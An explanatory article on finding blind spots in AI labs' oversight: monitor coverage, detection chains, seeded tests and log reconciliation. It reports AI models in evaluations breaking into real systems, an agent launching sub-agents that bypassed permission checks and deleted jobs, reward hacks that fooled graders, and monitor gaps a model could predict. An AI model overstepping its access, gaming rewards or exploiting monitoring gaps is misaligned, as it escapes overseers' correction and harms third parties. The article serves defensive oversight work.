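# How an AI lab can find the blind spots in its own oversight

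## What does it mean for a lab's oversight to have a blind spot?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system receives, produces and does, so that someone can correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do this partly with people and increasingly with other AI models. An overseer is any person or program that judges a model's inputs, outputs or actions. A lab's oversight stack is all of its overseers, plus the filters and handovers between them.

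A blind spot is a region of the input space where bad cases get through because no overseer sees them, because an overseer misjudges them, or because they drop out of the process before anyone acts. A single mistake is not enough to make a blind spot. A bad case is one that the lab would want to stop or correct if it knew the full facts. The input space is everything an overseer could have to judge, including cases that have not yet occurred, and a region is any part of it that one can describe, such as chemistry questions in Swahili. The region has to be describable so that the lab can act on it. A lab can do little if it knows only that it misses one bad case in twenty, but if it also knows that most of the misses are in Swahili, it can hire Swahili speakers.

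### The layers, in the order a model meets them

Oversight of a model starts in training. Human raters see a prompt with two or more possible answers and give a preference or a score. People are too slow to rate millions of answers, so developers use their ratings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number estimating how highly people would rate the answer. Developers then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the main model learns to produce it. Errors in other layers of oversight don't usually have this effect.

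Once the model is in use, blocking classifiers check its traffic live. A blocking classifier is a model that takes in a user's request, the response as it is generated, or both, and outputs a score. If the score is above a threshold, the system stops the response. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company's generally released models ship with such safeguards.

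The next layer deals mainly with agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. An agent leaves a transcript, a record of what it wrote and did. An offline monitor is an AI model that reads these transcripts afterwards and flags anything that looks suspicious. Labs apply the same idea to ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic described a system that summarises users' interactions so that people can focus on the worrying ones. Anthropic gave the system a list of potential harms but also instructed it to flag overtly harmful use that the list does not quite describe.

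Human reviewers come last. They receive whatever the earlier layers send them, often a summary, and decide whether to dismiss or escalate the case. But people can also review at other points in the process, and they see different things at each. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch a wrong value in one of the agent's commands. The paper concludes that an evaluation of oversight should measure whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, since the presence of an approval button does not prove either.

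These layers also differ in what counts as catching a problem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates real-time oversight, which can halt or change a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which leads to retraining or redesign so that the harm does not recur. A blocking classifier is a form of real-time oversight. An offline monitor may detect a database deletion an hour later, which is useful but too late to prevent it.

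No list of formal layers is quite complete. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also includes informal monitoring by staff during ordinary use, checks on proposed code changes, and a channel for reports from outside users. These sometimes catch what the other layers miss, but their contribution is hard to quantify.

### Three kinds of blindness

A case may never reach an overseer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, until April 2026. The quality of the classifiers made no difference to those chats. A case may also reach an overseer only in part, as when a transcript arrives at the monitor with stretches of activity missing.

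An overseer can also receive a case intact and still judge it wrongly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic tried its training monitors on known "reward hacks", tricks by which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In one hack that exposed a gap, the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the AI grader accepted it, even though the grader could see the answer. A confident miss occurs when an overseer passes a bad case as fine and is highly confident in that verdict.

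Finally, an overseer may flag a case correctly, but the flag may be lost before a person sees it. Offline monitors produce far more flags than people can read, so labs put further automated filters between the monitor and the reviewer. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that these filters can discard transcripts the monitor rightly flagged. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. Most of the rest are presumably false alarms, but we can't tell from these two figures alone how many are real problems.

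Charnock and colleagues divide the assessment of monitoring along the same lines, into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. The division is useful mainly because each kind of failure needs a different fix. A more accurate monitor does not help with traffic that never reaches it, and monitoring more traffic may worsen the backlog of cases awaiting review.

### The chain from event to response

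For a bad case that has to pass through all these steps, the chance that somebody finally recognises it is a product:

**chance of being caught = monitoring coverage × recall × survival through later filters × reviewer recognition**

Monitoring coverage is the share of a stated body of activity that an overseer examines; in this formula the body of activity is the set of bad cases. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the overseer flags. Survival is the share of those correct flags that get past the later filters and queues, and reviewer recognition is the share of the survivors that a person sees for what they are. Take invented values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, and follow 1,000 bad cases through:

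| Step | Share that gets through | Bad cases remaining | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer receives the case | 0.9 | 900 | 100 |
| The monitor flags it | 0.9 | 810 | 90 |
| The flag survives later filters | 0.5 | 405 | 405 |
| A reviewer recognises it | 0.8 | 324 | 81 |

The result is about 0.32. A lab with this stack could truthfully report that its monitor has 90% recall even though about two in three bad cases escape. Making the monitor perfect would raise the total only to 0.36, while raising survival from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.58.

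Pistillo and colleagues call the quantity at the end of the chain "end-to-end detection efficacy" and propose that governments ask for it. GovAI would have companies publish its components: the fraction of model outputs they monitor, the fraction of artificial attack transcripts that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers then escalate. The second figure sensibly combines recall with survival, because flags that no one reads are of little use to an outsider.

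The multiplication is valid only if each factor is measured on the bad cases that reach that step. Suppose half of all bad cases are crude and half subtle, and that the monitor and the reviewer each recognise every crude case and no subtle one. Tested separately on the full mixture, each scores 0.5, and the product is 0.25. But the monitor passes only crude cases to the reviewer, who recognises all of them, so the true figure (ignoring the other two factors) is 0.5. If the reviewer instead recognised only subtle cases, the scores and their product would be the same, but the true figure would be zero. Testing the components separately therefore doesn't show how well the whole chain performs.

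### Averages, bases and the word "coverage"

The first factor in the formula is the share of bad cases that monitoring covers, but labs report the share of traffic it covers, because they can count traffic. The two shares match only if bad cases are spread evenly across traffic. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during cybersecurity evaluations. The monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations, so the first factor for those monitors was zero in that incident.

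So a coverage figure means little unless the lab states what activity it is a percentage of. For example, covering 99% of sessions on the lab's main coding platform is very different from covering 99% of everything its agents do.

Changing the base can even reverse a trend. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) studied a vision-language model, an AI that judges images, as it checked whether simulated robots had completed their tasks. When the robot's control policy improved, there were fewer undetected failures of one type per attempt, but the checker became worse at catching the failures that remained, because these now occurred in different situations. Suppose that 100 attempts once produced 40 failures, 8 of them undetected, and now produce 10 failures, 5 of them undetected. Undetected failures have fallen from 8% to 5% of attempts but risen from 20% to 50% of failures. The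 experiment covered two simulated tasks and established the central effect in only one setting, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

Averages can hide a blind region in much the same way. If an overseer has 95% recall on 99% of bad cases and zero recall on the other 1%, its overall recall is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0, or just over 94%. Nobody would suspect from that figure that the overseer misses every bad case in one region. A test on 1,000 bad cases with the same mix would produce about 60 misses, about 10 of them from the blind region. Those 10 would look like random errors unless someone sorted the misses by subject, language or type of action.

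Researchers use the word "coverage" for several unrelated quantities, which causes confusion. Monitoring coverage, as above, is about what an overseer examines. Test coverage is the share of a stated list of situations that testing has tried, and it can be complete while most live traffic goes unmonitored. In the literature on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, "coverage" means the share of cases an overseer decides itself instead of passing them on, though "acceptance rate" is a clearer name. In computer security, *Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) lists 85 items worth recording, such as login records and changes to firewall rules, and measures coverage as the share of them that a tool captures. One tool, Auditbeat, captures 75.3%. A tool could score 100% while running on only half of a company's machines.

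### Today's traffic and possible inputs

All of these rates depend on the mixture of cases used to calculate them, usually the lab's current one. That weighting is right for everyday errors, because an error that users meet a thousand times a day deserves more attention than one they meet once a year. It works badly for rare harm, because this month's records may contain no cases from some regions, and worse for deliberate harm. The requests chosen by a person with a harmful aim, or by a model pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, are not a random sample of last month's traffic. If their activity falls in a blind region, recall for that activity is zero, even when average recall is high.

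A small gap in oversight is more likely to matter as a system takes more actions, even if the system isn't trying to exploit it. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) describes a monitor that covers 99% of the pathways by which a system can affect the world. If the system takes n independent actions, the chance that at least one falls in the gap is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 63% after 100 actions. This calculation doesn't apply to an agent that repeats one kind of action a hundred times, because the monitor may cover all of those actions or none of them. Missing all of them is much worse than missing a single stray action.

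A lab can state what share of a list of inputs it has tested, but not what share of all possible inputs the list represents, because possible inputs have no countable total. Developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes, no one can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance.

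Oversight can also develop new blind spots as models change. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, examined five sources of information that overseers use, including models' behaviour and written reasoning. Drawing on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, it concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. This conclusion is more informed opinion than measurement. If it is right, a monitor that catches a certain kind of behaviour in today's model could miss it in the next one, even if nobody changes the monitor.

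### Why an overseer's own output is not enough

Suppose a monitor flags 100 transcripts in a month and reviewers confirm that 40 of them are bad. The lab now knows that 40% of the flags were correct, but it does not know the monitor's recall, which is the share of all bad transcripts that the monitor flagged. Calculating recall requires the number of bad transcripts the monitor missed, and the monitor's output does not include that number. The same 100 flags could come from a month with no misses, when recall was 100%, or from a month with 960 misses, when recall was 4%.

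An unsure overseer at least records a low confidence score that someone can follow up. But when an overseer confidently misses a problem, it records the same result as it would for a correct pass, with no problem found and high confidence. A lab needs a source of truth outside the overseer to tell a confident miss from a correct pass.

A lab sometimes discovers a blind spot by accident. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, models that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. According to a letter from US Representative Casar's office, Anthropic itself said the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

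A second observer can also reveal blind spots, but only if it can see what the first cannot. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI raises what seems to be a decisive objection, that if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, this agreement is little evidence of whether the monitor catches subtler misbehaviour.

The more deliberate method is the seeded test, in which someone plants a known bad case among those under review and checks whether the overseer catches it. Pistillo and colleagues point to precedents that US regulators already require. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the organisers know. Whoever planted the case knows the right answer, so a miss is clear however confident the overseer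 was. The method probably makes overseers look somewhat better than they are, since, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect a test. GovAI adds that the results are informative only if the artificial attacks resemble real ones. A seeded test also gives no information about areas where nobody thought to plant a case.

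## Which activity does no overseer look at?

If a lab logged activity that no overseer looked at, someone can still go back and read the logs. If the lab neither monitored nor logged the activity, it will know only about whatever damage the activity left behind.

### What Anthropic's monitors sample

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. Two offline monitors do most of the work. One runs on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only completions, meaning what the monitored model wrote. The other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt that the model was answering. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the security blog post ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) both set out the sampling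 rates, which describe the system in mid-July 2026:

| What the monitor reads | Body of activity | Share examined |
|---|---|---|
| Completions only | Completions with extended thinking from the most common agent scaffolds | All |
| Completions only | Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Prompts and completions | Activity from the most common coding scaffolds in which a tool call might have a serious effect | 25% |
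| Prompts and completions | Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Prompts and completions | Internal traffic in general | 0.02%, not consistently |

The second monitor also reads everything that the first one flags. As a result, roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches the second monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and returning the results to it.

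Each percentage in the table is a share of something different, so we can't average them into one coverage figure without knowing the volumes. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic's staff and their agents make 10 million model calls in one week. Common agent tools make 4 million of them, and a monitor reads them all. Other agents make another 1 million, and a monitor reads 5% of those, or 50,000. The remaining 5 million are ordinary requests, of which a monitor reads 0.02%, or 1,000. The company could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of calls from common agent tools, 81% of agent calls, or 41% of all calls.

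Small samples are useful for measuring common problems but bad at catching rare ones. If 1% of the 5 million ordinary requests had a fault, the sample of 1,000 would contain about ten examples, enough for someone to notice. If only ten of the 5 million were harmful, the sample would have about a 0.2% chance of including any of them (1 − 0.9998¹⁰).

What a lab sees also depends on whether it samples single calls or whole tasks. Suppose an agent makes 500 calls during a task, in a category the lab samples at 0.2%. If the lab samples calls at random, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰) of reading at least one, but it will usually read only one or two, and those may well be harmless. If it samples whole tasks, it has a 0.2% chance of reading this one, but then it reads all of it.

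Anthropic also leaves some activity out on purpose. The monitors cover only "most internal users", and they skip some non-coding use, though Anthropic logs most of that. According to thezvi, they also skip steps in which the model uses no tool, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. He objects that a model might use those steps to plan or to persuade the user, and he would give every output some random chance of being examined. That seems right to me as a sampling principle, although a very low rate would rarely catch an event that happens only once.

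Anthropic concedes that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of what goes unmonitored, so the monitors could miss a much larger share of bad cases than the percentages suggest.

The rates are already out of date. Anthropic's February report described offline monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. By 31 August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It also acknowledged that its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The website ai.rud.is places all of the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating in the category with 0.2% sampling. That is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute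 having run one of the tests itself.

### Eleven months without classifiers

The largest known gap of this kind is the already mentioned one in the traffic of contractors who talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. This traffic lacked the classifiers meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The gap opened in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with that safeguard. Over the eleven months it lasted, roughly 50,000 people with access to the company's human feedback platforms generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors lacked screening that could keep out someone who wanted to build such a weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers.

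This happened because the contractors' traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic never reached any record or reviewer, according to The Next Web. Anyone counting the contractors' alarms would have found none, the same result as if no contractor had ever asked about weapons.

Anthropic discovered the gap only in April 2026, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The Next Web does not explain what led to the discovery. In the same month, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web does not connect the two discoveries.

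Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could search them afterwards. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that a human had sent during the period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

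This is reassuring, but less so than it looks, because the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised, and staff read only transcripts that it had flagged. A bigger problem is that staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic accepts that before April 2026 a person with harmful aims could probably have got hired at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Finding nothing in those 30 transcripts is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 35 bad ones among the 378. I don't think there were 35, or necessarily any, but the sample is too small to rule that out.

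Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly short, while real help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi responds that a single conversation might be enough for a would-be attacker who is stuck on one or two specific problems. Neither side has direct evidence, but thezvi's point weakens any argument that relies on conversation length alone.

Since the discovery, Anthropic sees "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February report had rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic has raised that rating to low, explaining that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The faulty setting lasted eleven months partly because the people assessing the risk did not have those platforms on their list. The inventory discussed later covers how a lab should keep such a list.

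### Agents that left no record

The second case was much smaller, but Anthropic had less information about what happened. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI, and its offline monitors did not cover it. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. The monitors did not cover those agents either. One of these agents deleted many other jobs running on the cluster.

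Anthropic found out because of the deletion. The company believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but ai.rud.is points out that it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. Anthropic could reread what people had written in the contractors' case, but here it had only the damage and a plausible explanation for it. If the agent had copied files instead of deleting jobs, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

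Anthropic now has blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. But as of the August report, its offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all usage on the most sensitive clusters. A missed case on those clusters could do the most harm, so a lab might be expected to cover them first.

### How the base changes the figure

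OpenAI's published coverage looks far better than Anthropic's. Its statement that monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, cited earlier, dates from March 2026 and was about internal coding traffic. Later that year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a researcher into OpenAI alongside one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examines the system as it stood on 21 July. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of how much of the internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The share was 99.2% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but only 75% to 94% for agents that used GPT-5.5 or a stronger model through the Responses API.

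These numbers are consistent, because OpenAI was describing coding traffic in March and METR's lower estimate is about a different body of agent traffic in July. The March statement implies that fewer than one in every 1,000 units of activity went unmonitored. METR's figures imply at least eight in 1,000 for Codex and between 60 and 250 for the Responses API. Someone who read only the March statement, and took "coding traffic" to mean nearly everything OpenAI's agents do, would have underestimated the unmonitored share by a factor of at least 60.

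A monitor may also fail to read some of the traffic that is eligible for monitoring. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports METR's estimate that a fault, since repaired, left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unexamined from May to July. If 99.2% of traffic was eligible throughout and the monitor read 90% of that, coverage was about 89% (0.992 × 0.9). When the review began, the system also did not cover training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Counting those runs in the total would presumably lower coverage further.

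The two researchers had three weeks, access to OpenAI's internal code and interviews with about a dozen staff, yet METR's estimate still ranged from 75% to 94%. Such a wide range suggests that the total amount of agent traffic was hard to count. Without that total, a lab can't know what share of the traffic its monitor covers, even if it has good records of what the monitor examined.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well labs oversee their agents' actions. That would help, but readers could compare two labs only if both used the same denominator and defined "monitored" the same way.

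### Finding the routes without a monitor

A route is any path by which a request reaches a model, such as a chat website, a coding tool, a contractors' platform or a script on a cluster. The most general way to find unmonitored routes is to reconcile the monitor's log against an independent record of activity. It resembles checking a company's accounts against its bank statements, and it works as follows:

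1. Choose a record that exists whether or not the monitor runs, such as the computing time used, the bills for model calls, or the traffic on the network.
2. Match each entry in it to an entry in the monitor's log. That entry may be a verdict or a note that the sampling rule skipped the case.
3. Group the unmatched entries by route, user and tool.
4. Compare the number of examined cases on each route with the number that the sampling rate predicts.
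5. Find out why each discrepancy exists, and either add a monitor or record the exemption.

The fourth step needs some arithmetic, because a sampled route will always have many unexamined cases. With 0.2% sampling, a route that carries 1 million calls should produce about 2,000 examined cases, give or take 90. If the log contains 1,000, something is wrong. But a route with 500 calls should produce one examined case on average, and it will produce none about 37% of the time even when everything works. The log needs to include the cases that the sampling rule skipped, because otherwise a lab can't tell a small route that happened to have no samples from one whose calls never reach the monitor.

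Reconciliation would almost certainly have caught the contractor gap. The contractors generated about 12 million exchanges a month on average, so within weeks the billing or computing records would have shown millions of exchanges with no classifier result beside them. Reconciliation depends on the other record being independent. The flag that turned off the classifiers also turned off their logging, so two logs controlled by that flag would have matched. For the deleted jobs, the cluster's records of computing use could have revealed agents with no transcripts, but only if somebody had compared them with the transcripts before the employee started the task.

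Network records are the natural choice for evaluations that should have no internet access, because any outside connection is a discrepancy. After the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems from a test environment, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. In the letter of 2 September, the office noted that Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed whether anyone saw unusual outbound traffic before 23 July. Having someone responsible for reviewing the logs is as important as collecting them, since a log doesn't reveal a gap unless someone compares it with something else.

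A lab can also send a harmless test signal down every route. It might agree on a meaningless phrase that the classifier must always flag, send it from an ordinary account on each route, and check that the flag reaches the log and the reviewers' queue. The signal should be so easy to recognise that a failure can only mean a broken connection, whereas the seeded tests described earlier measure judgement. A single message from a contractor's account in May 2025 would have exposed the missing classifiers on the first day. However, a lab can test only the routes it knows about, and Anthropic's February assessment had left out the contractors' platforms. Test signals therefore work best after reconciliation has produced a list of routes.

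Anthropic now asks for something similar from outside organisations that run cybersecurity evaluations. Before each evaluation, they should verify that the test environment is sealed and have the model itself try to get out, under close human supervision and without internet access. The July incidents began because someone had left internet access open by mistake, so such a check would probably have prevented them.

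A lab can also raise an alert when a monitor stops producing output. This suits overseers that once worked and then stopped. Unless the lab had also specified what monitoring to expect on each route, the alert would have missed both of Anthropic's main cases, because the classifiers had never run on the contractors' traffic and the unmonitored agents had no monitor to begin with. It would have been more useful in a third failure in the August report, which thezvi quotes at length. Someone had misconfigured the filters that were supposed to remove certain transcripts of misbehaving models from Anthropic's training data, and they removed none of those transcripts for several generations of models before anyone noticed. An alert for a filter that removes nothing takes little effort, though the lab has to decide how long a gap in output is normal. A classifier for biological weapons may have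 nothing to flag on a quiet route for weeks, so the alert should track how many cases the classifier examined, not how many it flagged.

In the strictest method, the system that runs the model checks that a working monitor covers the route a request arrived by, and refuses the request if none does. This is the only one of the four methods that acts before harm occurs, and it would have stopped the agents on the sensitive cluster from starting. Anthropic has moved some way towards it. By the end of August it had set its clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

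Exemptions can defeat default refusal, however. The flag on the contractors' traffic was in effect an exemption, and a system that accepted it as valid would have let all 133 million exchanges through. If exemptions expired after 30 days and a named person had to renew them, someone would have had to approve that one about eleven times. Default refusal also disrupts work. When a monitor breaks down, the work that depends on it stops, and staff will press for exceptions. A lab will probably reserve strict refusal for its most sensitive systems and rely on reconciliation elsewhere.

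All four methods establish only whether an overseer received the activity, and not whether it judged the activity well.

### Activity that is unseen by design

Some gaps exist because a lab has agreed not to keep a customer's data. Anthropic has such terms with certain business customers. A blocking classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can reread the conversation later or compare it with earlier ones. This makes it harder to detect harm spread over many requests, none of which looks bad alone. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account to attack that customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

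Anthropic is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. This would close part of the gap, but it would be worse for customers with good reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals or law firms, and ai.rud.is predicts that some heavily regulated customers will leave. The contractor case supports retention, since Anthropic could search those conversations only because it still had them. It doesn't settle the question, because the people whose data the company keeps are the ones harmed if somebody steals it. A lab that agrees to retain nothing can still use its billing records to work out how much traffic it will never be able to review.

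Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. A person who runs such a model on their own machine sends no requests to the developer, so the developer has no transcripts, classifier results or bills to reconcile. The developer can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million users. The blogger at ai.rud.is considers GLM 5.3, which is freely available, as capable as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Theft would put a closed model in the same position, and Anthropic does not claim that its security could stop the most capable state attackers.

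## How often is a known bad case caught?

An overseer may receive a bad case and still pass it as fine, and its records don't include a count of these misses. A lab can look for them by planting bad cases, searching old records again, replaying a known incident, or having someone read a random sample of what the overseer passed. The first three methods can prove that the overseer misses bad cases, but only random sampling can put an upper limit on how many it misses. At the volumes labs handle, that limit is usually high.

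Without a method like these, a lab can know that its oversight misses some cases but not how often. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened the model's training environments, the tasks it would practise on, for flaws that reward cheating. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the screening found many flaws and missed others, but the company had not measured how effective the screening was.

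### Planting bad cases

Researchers run a seeded test on an offline monitor by constructing transcripts in which an agent does something harmful. GovAI calls these synthetic attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI both use them, and GovAI knows of no other company that has published anything about its offline monitoring. The tests are easy to repeat, and because the researchers choose the harm, they can measure recall separately for each kind of attack.

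Later filters can discard a planted attack that the monitor has flagged. In the evaluations in Anthropic's August risk report, a second-stage filter reportedly cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also removed most of the transcripts that the monitor had correctly flagged.

Reviewers would struggle without such a filter, because roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and people read only about 50. If nearly all of the flagged transcripts are false alarms, a 185-fold cut leaves about 540. That is still about ten times what people read, so either the filter removes a larger share of transcripts in live use than it did in the tests, or something else shortens the queue.

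GovAI criticises Anthropic for publishing the first sort of figure without the second. Testing the filter partly answers this criticism, but an outsider would still want to know how often reviewers recognise a planted attack that reaches them. Anthropic has clarified a similar ambiguity before. Three days after publishing its April update, it added a note that its red-teaming of training monitoring had covered only one key component of the system.

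GovAI's objection to OpenAI's evidence is that employees may report only obvious misbehaviour. For example, employees might report only the 10 obvious cases among 100 bad transcripts. If the monitor flags the same 10 and nothing else, it has flagged every transcript that employees reported, but its recall is 10%.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

A monitor that flags everything will catch every planted attack. A seeded test therefore also needs harmless cases, preferably ones that resemble the attacks.

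*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) built such a test for reward hacks. An AI agent had to match customer orders with delivery records and could see a score for the share of orders it had completed. The agent could inflate this score by tampering with what the score counted. Honest mistakes, such as recording the wrong quantity, could also make the score too high. To tell these apart, Kezendirane replayed each episode, undid any tampering in the final state and checked whether the score fell. The monitors never saw the resulting labels.

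A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 60 episodes. Fourteen contained an attempt to game the score, 35 were honest failures and 9 were honest successes; Kezendirane left out the other two. The monitors then judged the episodes:

| Monitor | Attempts caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that defines cheating by its effect | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt that lists the forbidden actions | 13 | 20 |
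| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt that defines cheating by its effect | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, with no AI model | 14 | 1 |

Changing the small model's instructions only traded misses for false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the more capable model, was better at separating cheating attempts from honest failures that also had inflated scores. Given a random case from each group, Llama gave the cheating attempt the higher suspicion score 64% of the time with the first prompt, and Gemini 80%. Guessing would achieve 50%.

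With only 14 attempts, these numbers are rough. The 95% interval for Gemini's 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93 and overlaps with Llama's. Gemini's 9 catches out of 14 are compatible with a recall anywhere from 39% to 84%. Both models are also much weaker than the ones Anthropic uses as monitors. For these reasons, the study is more useful for understanding how monitors fail than for estimating how often they do.

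Its most useful result is about a trick that none of the prompts or rules mentioned. On five scripted episodes of this trick, Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but never flagged them, even when its instructions defined cheating by the effect on the score. It also flagged none of 25 new episodes. Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 harmless look-alikes, but its explanations described actions that had never happened. When Kezendirane gave Llama more evidence, it also flagged 15 of the harmless episodes.

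So a lab that only counted flags would have picked the wrong monitor. A lab should also check a sample of the explanations, and leave some kinds of misbehaviour out of the monitor's instructions so that it can test on them. The second precaution matters because the two fixed rules caught every attempt of the kinds they described but did not cover the new trick.

### Searching old records again

A lab that keeps its transcripts can search them later with a better tool or a better idea of what to look for. Anthropic had to do this more than once after the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models got into real systems.

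On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that happened during evaluations. In each one, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a faulty setting had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into unrelated systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

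In its assessment of 9 September, Anthropic explained how it had found the first three incidents. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose quickly, it had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but they missed some. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon a task that had become impossible, but another faulty setting prevented it, and it went on to break into a third party's machine.

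A week before this disclosure, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months, compared with three months for the earliest of the others. GovAI wants companies to publish the delay between an attack and its detection, and this case is a good argument for doing so. It also suggests that an outsider's request can expose a gap before the outsider has examined anything.

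Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and logs of agents started by other agents. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%.
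2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million more closely.

This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases that Anthropic considers significantly less severe, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. The cases Anthropic has identified had minimal real-world impact.

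The wider search's findings are solid, but its recall is again unknown, so it may have missed other incidents. Finding all four known incidents is only a small test of recall. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The real assurance is probably weaker than this suggests, because the people who designed the search knew what those four looked like.

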